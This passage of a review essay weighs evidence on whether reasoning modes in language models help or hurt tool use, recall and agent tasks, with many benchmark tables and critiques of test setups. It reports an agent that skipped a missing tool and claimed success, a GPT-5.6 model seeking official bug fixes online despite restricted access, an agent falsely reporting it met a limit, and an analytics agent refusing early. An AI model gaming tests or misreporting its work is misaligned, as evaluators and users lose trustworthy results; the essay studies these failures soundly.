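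| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Tool hallucination | Wrongly answered directly | BFCL score | ToolSandbox score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5% | 17.1% | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| Reward for the right choice | 5.7% | 24.8% | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| TRUST | 17.8% | 5.1% | 48.0 | 56.4 |

With the simple reward, the model nearly stopped hallucinating tools but did much worse on ToolSandbox, a test of longer conversations with tools. This is the same trade-off that Yin and colleagues describe. With TRUST, tool hallucination fell by more than half and both general scores rose. The model was a thinking model in both cases, so the same kind of training can weaken or strengthen restraint, depending on what it rewards.

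Work on training agents fits this view. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for right answers increasingly call tools more than their tasks need as training proceeds. In *ASTRA* (2026), agents learned which tools to ignore only when irrelevant tools were mixed into their training tasks.

Rewards don't explain everything, because switching thinking on made Qwen3-8B misuse unsuitable tools far more often without changing its weights. Training may have produced different habits in each mode, or the reasoning trace may itself supply arguments for making the call. Prompted reasoning can also reduce tool calls. When Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, told models to reason about whether they needed a tool, two Llama models described the calls they would make but then made almost none.

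### Missing tools and supplied values

To avoid inventing a missing tool, a model has to detect that the tool is absent. This is a different task from continuing to use an order number it was given, although the two failures look alike.

The no-tool condition hardly tests whether a model abandons information in the prompt, because there is no tool list to ignore. The whole system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", and the user names a tool as if it existed, so a model that plays along has accepted a false suggestion. In the condition with an unsuitable tool, a model that invents another tool does disregard the list, while one that calls the listed tool for the wrong purpose uses the list badly. The benchmark counts both errors in one rate. The prompt in this condition also encourages calls by telling the model to "conduct function calling", though it adds "if needed".

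Yin and colleagues print a response that shows one of the two failures without the other. The user asks for a transfer of $500 from account ACC_001 to ACC_002, with no tool available. The model trained on SynTool writes a call to `transfer_money` anyway, which counts as a hallucination, but both account numbers and the amount are correct.

The reward explanation doesn't apply to lost values either. A model that changes an order number during training will usually fail the task and receive no reward, so training on solvable tool tasks should strengthen accurate copying. Yin and colleagues did not test this, though they could have run their saved checkpoints on tasks with a suitable tool and an exact identifier and counted how often the models kept the identifier unchanged. Reasoning training is also not necessary for models to invent functions, since Qi's small models did so without it when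 given long reasoning budgets.

### Larger and newer models

Yin and colleagues found the largest increases in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the three pairs with 235 billion or more, the reasoning version's rate was 2.4 to 8.8 points higher. The models in each pair are separate and may differ in other ways, and all of them are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

No independent group appears to have rerun the benchmark. The nearest comparison, from Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, had the opposite result. On When2Call, the test they used for their hallucination figures, the non-thinking Qwen3-235B had a tool hallucination rate of 83.0%, compared with 41.5% for the 4-billion-parameter thinking model and 14.7% for the 8-billion one. The models differ in size and training, so this doesn't show that thinking helps, but the ranking of thinking and non-thinking models evidently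 depends on the test.

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) provides the best evidence on commercial models. Iyer gave ten hosted models 60 prompts designed to provoke faulty calls, and supplied each model's tools in two ways. The models made 34 calls to invented tools when the tools were described as text in the prompt, as in Yin and colleagues' benchmark, and 3 when the programming interface enforced the list. All 3 came from two of the weakest models. Claude Opus 4.8, since superseded, invented no tools in either setting. It made eight errors, all with the text description, by supplying values of the wrong type. Iyer didn't compare thinking with non-thinking modes, so the results show that the failure is rarer in this stronger model but not whether thinking makes it more common.

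Newer models can still fail to tell the user that a tool is missing. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests in-car assistants on a set of tasks, some of which have a necessary tool removed. *TRACE* (2026) describes one such task, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 had no control for the fan speed. The agent skipped that step and reported success. When it used the same model with written instructions refined from earlier failures, it noticed the missing control and told the user.

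## The view that thinking usually helps and many losses come from the test setup

The explanations so far all assume that thinking does some damage. The opposing view is that thinking helps with most tasks, and that many reported losses come from tests that stop the model before it answers, change its prompt or compare it with a different model. The best evidence for this view comes from comparisons of the same model with and without thinking, and from an experiment in which changing one setting removed nearly all of a large loss.

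### Gains when the same model thinks

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested six models on two sets of factual questions, with thinking on and off. SimpleQA questions are about single facts, such as who received a certain award in 2010. FRAMES questions combine facts that would normally come from several documents, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. In each cell, the first figure is with thinking off and the second is with thinking on. The models declined to answer the remaining questions.

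| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, right | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 22.0% → 47.1% | 61.9% → 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 50.4% → 52.8% | 42.0% → 37.1% |
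| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 8.3% → 17.0% | 64.3% → 37.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8.6% → 18.3% | 37.0% → 34.1% |

Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two losses, both for Qwen3 on SimpleQA, amount to four or five questions out of 800.

Some of the gains from thinking come from models answering more questions. With thinking off, GPT-5 declined three quarters of the FRAMES questions. The accuracy of its attempted answers also rose with thinking on, from 58% to 81%. For Gemini on SimpleQA, that accuracy rose only from 30% to 32%, so nearly all of its gain came from attempting more questions.

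These results are weak evidence about how thinking affects the use of supplied information, because the models in both tests had no documents and answered from memory. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that even a meaningless trace helped recall. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised accuracy on a version of SimpleQA to 26.2%, from 20.6% without thinking. In the sonnet experiment by Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, irrelevant text lowered accuracy when the answer depended on examples in the prompt. The models and tasks differ, but a gain in recall doesn't guarantee better use of the prompt.

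Newer models have overtaken all six in the table, so their scores are out of date, but the direction of the effect has held up better. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on facts from Wikipedia. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to that point, but not when asked about them directly.

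Thinking can also help when the prompt contains the material. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which asks models to sort astronomical alerts into five classes, thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B by 7 to 12 points. But it made almost no difference in a test reported in *CT0* (2026), which gave two large models 171 cybersecurity subtasks and ample room for reasoning. One model solved 97 with thinking and 96 without, and the other solved 93 both times.

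### More thinking after the first gain

Turning thinking on is different from making a thinking model think longer. In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested longer thinking on 14 models and found no consistent improvement. o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high.

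Wrong answers often became more common, mainly because the models attempted questions they had previously declined. Such questions accounted for 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA. In one trace, the model guesses that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005", makes up supporting details, and ends up fairly sure of the date.

Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the lack of improvement. Let A be the right answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model and R̂ the answer it finally gives. If the model can't consult anything else, then

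I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Thinking can extract what the model learned in training, but can't add to it. If A is equally likely to be any of m possible answers, it follows that

P(R̂ ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m.

If the model never learned a person's birthday, there are 365 possible answers (m = 365) and it has no information about which is right (I = 0), so it will be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks.

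This limit doesn't apply to abandonment, where the prompt already contains the information the model needs, such as an order number the user typed. A flat accuracy curve in a memory test is therefore not evidence that long thinking makes models lose information in the prompt.

Further thinking helped when the model could get evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The model may have improved with the tool because it searched more, not because it used each result better.

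### An analytics agent that stopped refusing

In Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, the subject is an agent that answers business questions from the data of a large online marketplace. It looks up how the company's tables are structured, queries them and explains the result. Two configurations, called "Fast" and "Reasoning", each answered 50 questions three times:

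| Result over 150 runs | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused early | 73% | 0% |
| Answered with real data | 21% | 73% |
| Reached the limit on rounds of tool calls | 0 runs | 24 runs |
| Average lookups of table structure | 0.77 | 6.4 |
| Exceeded the allowance for such lookups | 1% | 77% |
| Average time | 41 seconds | 119 seconds |

The Reasoning configuration was far more useful, but its typical failure was exploring too much. On 41 of the 50 questions, it changed which tables it chose or how it interpreted the question between repetitions. Answers with real data rose from about 32 to 110, while answers that contradicted the agent's own query results rose only from 8 to 11.

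The comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking. The tools and instructions were the same, but Kolli and colleagues keep the models anonymous and describe the change as a model upgrade, so the configurations may use different models. The Fast runs also failed the study's validity check, which is meant to catch problems such as a broken login. Under the study's rules, a failed batch should be thrown out or rerun before comparing quality. The drop in refusals may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

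The agent's mistakes also don't show that it abandoned information in its prompt. In half of its 30 runs on finance questions, the Reasoning configuration did not use the company's official table. But the official sources were listed in the graders' answer key, and the agent did not have that guidance. Kolli and colleagues leave providing it to future work.

### Reasoning attached to each argument

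If thinking helps, it may help most right where the model writes a value. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, add an extra argument called "think" to every function. The model writes its reasoning there before the real arguments, and the program deletes it before running the function, so the result is unaffected:

f′(P, think) = f(P),

where P stands for the real arguments. Some arguments also get a reasoning field of their own. A scoring formula selects them according to how much they depend on other arguments, how complex their type is and how strict their rules are.

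In the shop example, the model could note, just before filling in the order number, that the user asked to cancel 48213. A correct note would put the right value close to where the model needs it. If the model miscopied the number, the conflict experiments suggest that it would often follow the incorrect note.

On ToolBench, a large collection of tasks using real online services, the method raised the average share of tasks completed by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points for seven models from 2024. GPT-4o judged the arguments produced with the method better in 69.6% of comparisons and those produced without it better in 18.2%.

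This modestly supports the idea that reasoning improves function arguments. Both versions already reasoned between tool calls, so the test is more about where the reasoning goes than whether the model should think. Wei and colleagues also refined the wording of the new fields over five rounds. The judge, itself one of the tested models, chose between the two sets of arguments rather than checking each value against the request. The ordinary calls tended to win on simple functions with one argument, a category that includes `cancel_order`. Wei and colleagues think extra reasoning adds needless complexity to these calls.

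### How an output limit creates a loss

A response that reaches its output limit before giving an answer scores zero. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models, testers often reuse a limit set for a model that doesn't think, which leaves too little room for the reasoning.

Suppose a thinking model gets a share a of its finished tasks right, but the limit stops it on a share t of all tasks. Its measured accuracy is

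(1 − t) × a.

A token limit can make thinking appear harmful when unfinished responses count as wrong. If a model scores 80% without thinking and 85% on the responses it finishes with thinking, thinking will appear harmful once the limit cuts off more than about 6% of responses. Leaving out the unfinished tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the hardest tasks often need the longest traces. The tester has to raise the limit and run them again.

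*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Agents answer the same questions about invented business records as the number of listed tools grows from 8 to 128. Each request names a workspace, a region and a collection, and only tools that match all three are right, so the agent has to use supplied information to choose.

Each response was limited to 1,024 tokens, and for many models reasoning counted towards that limit. The limit looked generous judging by successful runs, in which half of the responses used no more than 152 tokens and 99% used no more than 476.

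Across 21 configurations, the longer list lowered the success rate by 12.3 points. In 849 of the failed runs, the agent called no tool, and in 838 of those it had reached the output limit. The automatic grader labeled all 849 as errors of "selection", which makes it look as if the models struggled to pick the right tool. For nine configurations, the researchers could see how many tokens went to reasoning. Of the 171 first responses that reached the limit with 128 tools listed, 120 contained only reasoning, and most of those came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

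They then reran the six configurations that reached the limit most often, with both the original limit and one sixteen times higher:

| Model | Runs stopped by the limit, 1,024 tokens | Runs stopped by the limit, 16,384 tokens | Effect of longer tool list, 1,024 tokens | Effect of longer tool list, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.9% | 0.0% | −62.8 points | −2.1 points |
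| GLM-5.3 | 69.8% | 1.4% | −61.8 points | −2.8 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 51.4% | 0.0% | −46.5 points | −4.2 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37.5% | 0.0% | −35.1 points | −3.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.9% | 0.0% | −29.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 30.6% | 0.0% | −26.4 points | −4.2 points |
| **All six** | | | −43.7 points | −2.7 points |

The shares of stopped runs are for the 128-tool list. Raising the limit removed 41 of the 43.7 points. For two comparison models that had rarely or never reached the limit, raising it changed the effect of the longer list by less than 3 points.

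A smaller increase could easily have led a tester to conclude that the limit was harmless. In a separate test of four configurations, Xu and colleagues raised the limit only fourfold. They had chosen two of the four, GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, because the limit affected them heavily. For these two, the higher limit still stopped 20% to 25% of the runs with 128 tools, and the average loss shrank only from 23.6 to 21.3 points.

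The experiment varied the number of tools and left thinking at its default for nearly every model, so it doesn't measure the effect of turning thinking on. It also doesn't explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the longer list of tools, although the limit stopped only 0.7% of its runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, among the newest models tested, lost no points even with the low limit.

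### A checklist of setup faults

An output limit is one of several faults that can make thinking look harmful:

| Fault | Effect on the comparison | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low output limit | Reasoning uses up the space for the answer | Share of responses that reach the limit |
| Discarded reasoning | The thinking model loses its plan between tool calls | Whether the program sends earlier reasoning back |
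| Mismatched software | The program misses calls that the model wrote | Raw text of runs with no recorded calls |
| Thinking forced by a prompt | The instructions change along with the thinking | Same prompt, using the model's own switch |
| Different models | Training and size change too | Same weights in both conditions |
| Misleading settings | "Off" may include thinking, or "on" may not | Reasoning tokens in each condition |
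| Small sample | Chance changes look like an effect | Number of tasks that changed in each direction |

Discarding a model's earlier reasoning can lower its scores almost as much as a low limit. MiniMax (2025), the Chinese company behind the model M2, reports that M2's score on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, fell from 87 to 64 when programs did not return its earlier reasoning. Its score fell from 44.0 to 31.4 on the web-research test BrowseComp, but only from 69.4 to 67.2 on software bugs. OpenAI advises developers to pass earlier output back at every turn or use an interface that keeps track of it. According to The Decoder, moving GPT-5 to that interface and preserving its reasoning raised a score on the related Tau benchmark from 73.9% to 78.2%. This fault affects only thinking mode, since a model in non-thinking mode has no earlier reasoning to lose.

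Mismatched software can completely hide a model's ability. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, changed only the software that presents the tools to a model and reads its calls, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on one part of BFCL rose from 0% to 96%. If thinking changes how a model formats its calls, a similar mismatch could produce a score gap between thinking and non-thinking modes even when the model chooses the same tools and arguments in both.

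Several faults in a test setup can also add up. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports scores of 78.9% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 53.5% for Phi-4-reasoning with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Without that limit, the reasoning model scored 72.2%, so most of the gap came from the limit. The two models were also trained differently, so the remaining 6.7 points can't be attributed to thinking alone.

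A loss measured on a small sample may be due to chance. Suppose that, out of n tasks, thinking changes b answers from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. In the constructed table near the start, b is 15, c is 10 and n is 100. The loss is 5 points and its standard error is also 5 points, so it could easily be chance. With the same proportions, the loss would reach two standard errors at about 400 tasks.

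### Which earlier findings survive

Several of the losses described earlier fail this checklist as evidence about thinking mode. The correlation that Cuadron and colleagues found between overthinking and unsolved bugs comes from comparing different models, as do most rows of Yin and colleagues' table on tool hallucination. Some of the losses that Żywot and colleagues found on GAIA amount to only a few questions. Li, Yu and colleagues found large drops in instruction following when they told models to reason step by step, but hardly any with built-in thinking, so the prompt may have caused the drops. The same doubt applies to the results from forced thinking on τ-bench. Qi's steep declines came from models that had no thinking mode and were made to fill a fixed budget.

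The test setup is a much weaker explanation for the results of Li, Shi and Li's conflict experiments, because a low output limit or a difference in training can't explain why a model's answer followed a reasoning trace that contradicted the evidence.

This objection also doesn't rule out reversals that are visible in a trace. If a model writes the right answer and later replaces it, as in the counting problem where it changed 220 to 198, the setup hasn't hidden a correct final answer. How common this is remains uncertain, since oracle stopping exaggerates it.

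The evidence that thinking hurts partly holds up in two comparisons that used the same model weights with thinking on and off. Senthil Kumar found that thinking made Qwen3 and Hunyuan worse at following precise formatting rules, though longer answers account for much of the loss in Qwen3. Qwen3-8B used unsuitable tools clearly more often with thinking on, although the prompts may have differed between the two settings.

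Some newer tests that compare the same model with and without thinking also show losses. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when given one example. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on the four tasks it had nearly mastered. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that thinking improved the overall perception and planning scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, now older models, but lowered their success at precise actions such as alignment. An average across all these tasks could easily show a gain despite that loss.

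Studies that favour thinking also contain evidence of how it can fail. Gekhman and colleagues found that false facts in a trace made a wrong final answer more likely. They also found that meaningless filler improved recall on SimpleQA only up to about 2,000 tokens, after which recall declined steadily up to 16,000.

Wang and Sang provide one of the few direct counts of how often a model disregards its tool list. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming problems and a single tool, `run_tests`. In 23 cases, the model instead tried to call the function it had been asked to write. This rose to 59 when they added a structure for the model to write out its thoughts. The increase is too large to be noise, but Llama-3.1-8B is an older model without a thinking mode, and it wrote out its thoughts only because of the prompt.

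The setup faults also occur outside laboratories. MiniMax discovered the problem of discarded reasoning through its users' own programs, whose agents really were performing worse. Those users need to send the reasoning back to the model, and an agent that runs out of space needs a higher limit. Neither change would correct a trace that had already miscopied the order number.

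## How often thinking lowers scores across models and tasks

How often thinking lowers accuracy varies a great deal with the model, the task and the way researchers add the thinking. Nobody knows how often thinking makes models abandon supplied information, and differences in accuracy can't measure this because scores also change for many other reasons.

### Answers that change in both directions

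Studies seldom publish the number of answers that thinking spoiled alongside the number it rescued. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, do so for 3,000 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of reading a person's fate from the time of birth. Half of the questions are about the rules. The other half supply a birth chart and ask for an interpretation. Two DeepSeek models answered everything once with thinking on and once with it off:

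| Model | Right only with thinking | Right only without | Overall change | Rule questions | Chart questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash | 328 | 285 | +1.4 points | +6.5 points | −3.7 points |
| V4 Pro | 465 | 263 | +6.7 points | +12.2 points | +1.3 points |

The overall change for Flash is small enough to be chance, yet 613 of its answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. If thinking spoiled a right answer by making a model abandon information in the prompt, that question must be among those the model got right only without thinking. In these runs, abandonment therefore spoiled right answers on at most 9.5% of the questions for Flash and 8.8% for Pro, and possibly on none.

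Flash's loss on chart questions may reflect abandoned information, because those questions put the necessary information in the prompt. But the answer key is a weak standard. Language models, including a DeepSeek chat model, wrote and checked it, and experts did not review it comprehensively. On chart questions about careers, six systems averaged only 37%, so many of the answers marked wrong may be disagreements about interpretation rather than misread charts. Li and Huang draw no conclusion about why any answer changed.

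### Turning thinking on in recent tests

The recent test closest to ordinary tool use is in *ToolSearcher* (2026). A model receives a user's request, searches a collection of 16,464 functions, and lists the ones the request needs, which is 2.35 on average. Three Qwen models did this for 765 requests with thinking off and on:

| Model | Share of needed functions listed | Share of listed functions needed | Exactly the right list |
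|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.2% → 40.0% | 43.0% → 40.8% | 18.2% → 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.5% → 40.0% | 41.0% → 41.1% | 17.8% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.0% → 27.5% | 46.6% → 28.0% | 24.7% → 12.6% |

*ToolSearcher* suggests that thinking leads models to read unnecessary meanings into the request or diverts the search from the function the user needs. The figures for the two Qwen3 models fit this only partly. With thinking on, the models missed more of the needed functions, but the ones they listed were about as likely to be right as before. This looks more like stopping the search too soon than being diverted. For Qwen3.6-27B, all three measures fell by 40% to 50%, which is roughly what would happen if four in ten responses contained no usable list. Checking this would require reading the raw responses.

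The same model can also call tools far less often when it thinks. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Qwen3-8B used a tool in 84% of molecule tasks with thinking off and in 12% with it on. On graph tasks, the share fell from 81% to 18%. However, the model had only 2,048 tokens for thinking, and in a related condition this limit cut off 84% of its thinking. The limit may therefore have caused the drop.

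Results on reading tasks are mixed. *PerSo* (2026) tests how well models understand conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Thinking lowered the scores of all three sizes of Qwen3.5 by 1.5 to 2.5 points on questions about what a person believes, but raised the scores of the two larger models by 5.5 and 7.75 points on another kind of question. *PerSo* offers the explanation that beliefs tend to be stated outright in the text, which leaves less to work out. The same explanation could apply to order numbers, which are also stated outright, but the losses are too small to support that conclusion.

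In other tests, thinking raised scores slightly. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B's rate of exact matches over 2,417 examples rose from 96.1% to 97.6% with thinking. In the cybersecurity test from *CT0*, the number of solved subtasks was almost unchanged for both models, but one of them completed 17 of 40 full challenges with thinking and 13 without.

### Agents forced to think before they act

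Some of the largest losses in tool use come from agents that had to think before every step. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, tested seven models in conversations with simulated users. The tasks were 115 Retail and 50 Airline requests from τ-bench and 224 requests to a phone assistant from ToolSandbox. The researchers added thinking in two ways:

- **A forced call.** The prompt orders the agent to call a function named `think` before any other call or reply.
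- **A prefix.** An agent that writes its actions as text must first write a passage beginning with "Thought:".

Neither is a thinking mode. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models that normally think anyway, so for them the test adds a second layer of thinking to the first. The table gives the changes in points, calculated from the printed scores:

| Model | Retail, forced call | Airline, forced call | Phone, forced call | Retail, prefix | Airline, prefix |
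|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.0 | −8.0 | −6.1 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | −6.0 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o | −6.2 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −30.4 | −38.0 | −19.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −6.7 | +3.8 | −0.2 | −3.9 | +4.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.1 | −16.0 | −0.6 | −6.1 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | | | | −31.8 | +6.0 |

The forced call lowered 17 of 18 scores. With the prefix, only 5 of 14 scores fell and 7 rose, although Li, Oh and colleagues write that a similar trend appears. Gemini lost 38 points on Airline with the forced call and none with the prefix, so the compulsory function call probably caused the drop, rather than thinking itself.

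Two of the printed differences don't match their scores. Gemini's Retail scores, 67.83% and 37.43%, differ by 30.40 points, but the paper gives 37.00. The second score is probably a misprint, since no whole number of successes in 115 or fewer runs comes to 37.43%. Thirty-five successes in 115 would be 30.43%, making the difference 37.40 points, much closer to the printed 37.00. For gpt-oss-120b on Airline, the scores differ by 16 points, but the paper gives 14. Neither error changes which score is higher.

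The Airline figures are also coarse, because each task is worth 2 points. GPT-5's 8-point loss amounts to four tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1's 3.8-point gain to about two. Apart from Gemini's, no single Retail or Airline loss from the forced call is clearly larger than chance would produce. But nearly all the changes are losses, which suggests that they aren't all due to chance.

#### What the agents left out

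Li, Oh and colleagues say the losses occur because thinking makes agents "introverted", so they tell users less. In one Retail task, a user wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order. Without the forced call, the agent warns that it can only cancel the whole order, and the user decides to keep everything. With the forced call, the agent asks for confirmation without giving this warning, the user agrees, and the task fails. In an Airline task, the agent doesn't mention that the user's return flight is already non-stop, and the user needlessly picks a different one.

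This failure is different from abandonment. The agent may have the right information and use it correctly in its own calls, but the user makes a bad choice because the agent didn't pass it on. The hose case is closer to abandonment, because in its reasoning the agent overlooks the restriction on cancelling single items. If the shop's policy in the prompt contained that restriction, the agent both ignored a rule it was given and failed to mention it to the user.

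To measure disclosure, the researchers had GPT-4.1 split each reply into single statements and count those that gave the user information. Nearly every model gave less information when forced to think. In a check on 20 DeepSeek-V3.1 conversations, the number of informative statements per conversation fell from 47.8 to 32.5 by GPT-4.1's count and from 47.1 to 37.8 by a human's. The effect is real, but the automatic counts may overstate its size.

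Disclosure doesn't explain the biggest loss well. DeepSeek-V3.1's long replies fell from 1.24 to 0.40 per task, but Gemini's hardly changed, going from 0.42 to 0.34. GPT-5's stayed at about 3, although its Airline and phone scores fell.

The proposed remedy is a short instruction to interact actively and disclose as much as possible. It raised the Retail scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 1.7 to 2.9 points and their Airline scores by 0 to 4. These gains are small, and the instruction may make agents better in general. The researchers tested it only on agents that were not forced to think, so whether it repairs the damage from forced thinking is unknown.

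### Distractors and longer reasoning

Researchers can also look for losses by designing tasks on which longer reasoning should do harm. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always 2, but each question also included one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. The test had 2,500 questions of each kind.

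The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked for a given amount of thinking. In the other, they let the model decide, collected five responses to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The model families failed differently:

- **Claude Opus 4** was almost perfect with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the probability statements and, when the researchers set the amount, to about 80% with the code.
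- **DeepSeek's R1** fell from 70% to 30% with five probability statements, but only when it chose its own length.
- **OpenAI's o3** was more stable, and longer reasoning set by the researchers improved its results with the code. Its weakness was familiar wording. When the distractors resembled famous paradoxes, it seemed to expect a hard problem, and it did better when additional distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

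R1's drop is weaker evidence than Claude's that longer thinking lowers scores, because confusion may have caused both R1's longer responses and its lower scores. This objection applies less to Claude, whose scores also dropped when the researchers set the amount of thinking.

In the traces for these questions, models did something close to overwriting. They were distracted, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. Gema and colleagues observed that the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt rather than ignoring it, which helps when all of the information matters. The shop assistant would be at risk if its prompt contained an old order number next to the one the user wants to cancel.

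In a related test, models predicted grades from several facts, some of them misleading. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on sensible assumptions and more on plausible but irrelevant facts. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt mostly corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant details, accuracy stayed high with long reasoning. These failures therefore do occur, but the results don't establish that they are common.

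All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published results for their successors on the same tasks. Newer Claude models improve with more thinking on other tasks, so it isn't safe to assume they still have Opus 4's weakness.

### Effort levels on coding and data agents

The best recent evidence on agents varies the effort setting and keeps the model, tasks and software fixed. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, did this with eight models. One of their tests was Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent solves 89 problems by typing commands into a computer. These are the shares solved:

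| Model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | | | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |
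| Kimi K3 | | 77.5% | | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | | 64.0% | 69.7% |

All three GPT-5.6 models scored higher with thinking than without it. Claude Sonnet 5, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lower at low effort than with thinking off. Sonnet 5 lost 18 points, too large a drop to dismiss as noise, and only got back to its thinking-off score at the highest effort setting.

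An agent can do more work with thinking off than at low effort. On tasks it solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort. An agent that can't think before acting can still learn by trying things and reading the results. Effort settings also affect how much an agent plans and how many tools it calls, so a low setting may limit planning and tool use in ways that turning thinking off does not.

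Higher effort lost some tasks that lower effort had solved, for every model. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high effort to the highest tested, it gained five tasks and lost eight. It is tempting to read these as tasks that thinking spoiled, but each agent had only one attempt per task at each level. If a model solves a task with probability p at both levels, the chance that it succeeds at the lower one and fails at the higher one is

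p(1 − p).

With one attempt at each thinking level, a model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 16% chance of solving it at one level and failing it at the next, even if its ability is unchanged. Sun and colleagues analysed another set of 113 tasks with four attempts at each level and still found lost tasks, at rates comparable to chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol looked for existing fixes more often at higher effort. On 44 software bugs from SWE-Bench Pro, it read the official fix in the project's history in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it still tried to find the fix online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at the highest. The model was looking for a shortcut to an answer it lacked, not for information the user had already given it. Removing the history also lowered its score at the highest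 effort from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the benefit of higher effort in the original test came from copying.

More checking doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the requirements. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical limit, but the result failed the grading program's check, while the low-effort run passed.

#### Newer models

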